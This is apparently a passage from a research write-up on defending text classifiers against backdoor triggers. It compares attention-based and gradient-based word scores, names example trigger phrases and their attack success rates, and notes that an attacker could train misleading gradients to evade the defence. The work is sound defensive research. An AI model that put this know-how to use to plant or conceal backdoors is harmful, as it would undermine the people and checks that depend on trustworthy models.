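Most of the triggers were rare words, which might have large gradients in any model. Giving the same words to a classifier without a backdoor would show how much this matters. Tests with trigger phrases partly answer the concern. In "james bond", the ordinary word "bond" got the high score, and the attack's success rate dropped from 83% to 2.2%. In "a crimson echo", "crimson" got the high score, and the rate dropped from 100% to 5.8%. Das and colleagues infer that the classifier had come to depend mainly on one word of each phrase.

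They tested the defence on news items using attention alone, the gradient norm alone, and the product of the two. Across three models and two ways of planting the backdoor, the product always gave the lowest attack success rate, with accuracy on clean texts as good or better. On film reviews, the highest attention score in a text and the highest gradient score each helped to separate clean texts from those with triggers, but the product separated them more sharply.

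The gradient norm alone was therefore less reliable at stopping these attacks, but the reason isn't clear. It may have ranked the wrong word first, or ranked the trigger first but with too low a score to exceed the threshold. Measuring how often each signal ranks the trigger first would distinguish the two. The defence also relies on the attacker not having manipulated the gradients, but an attacker who plants a backdoor by training the model could also train it to have misleading gradients.
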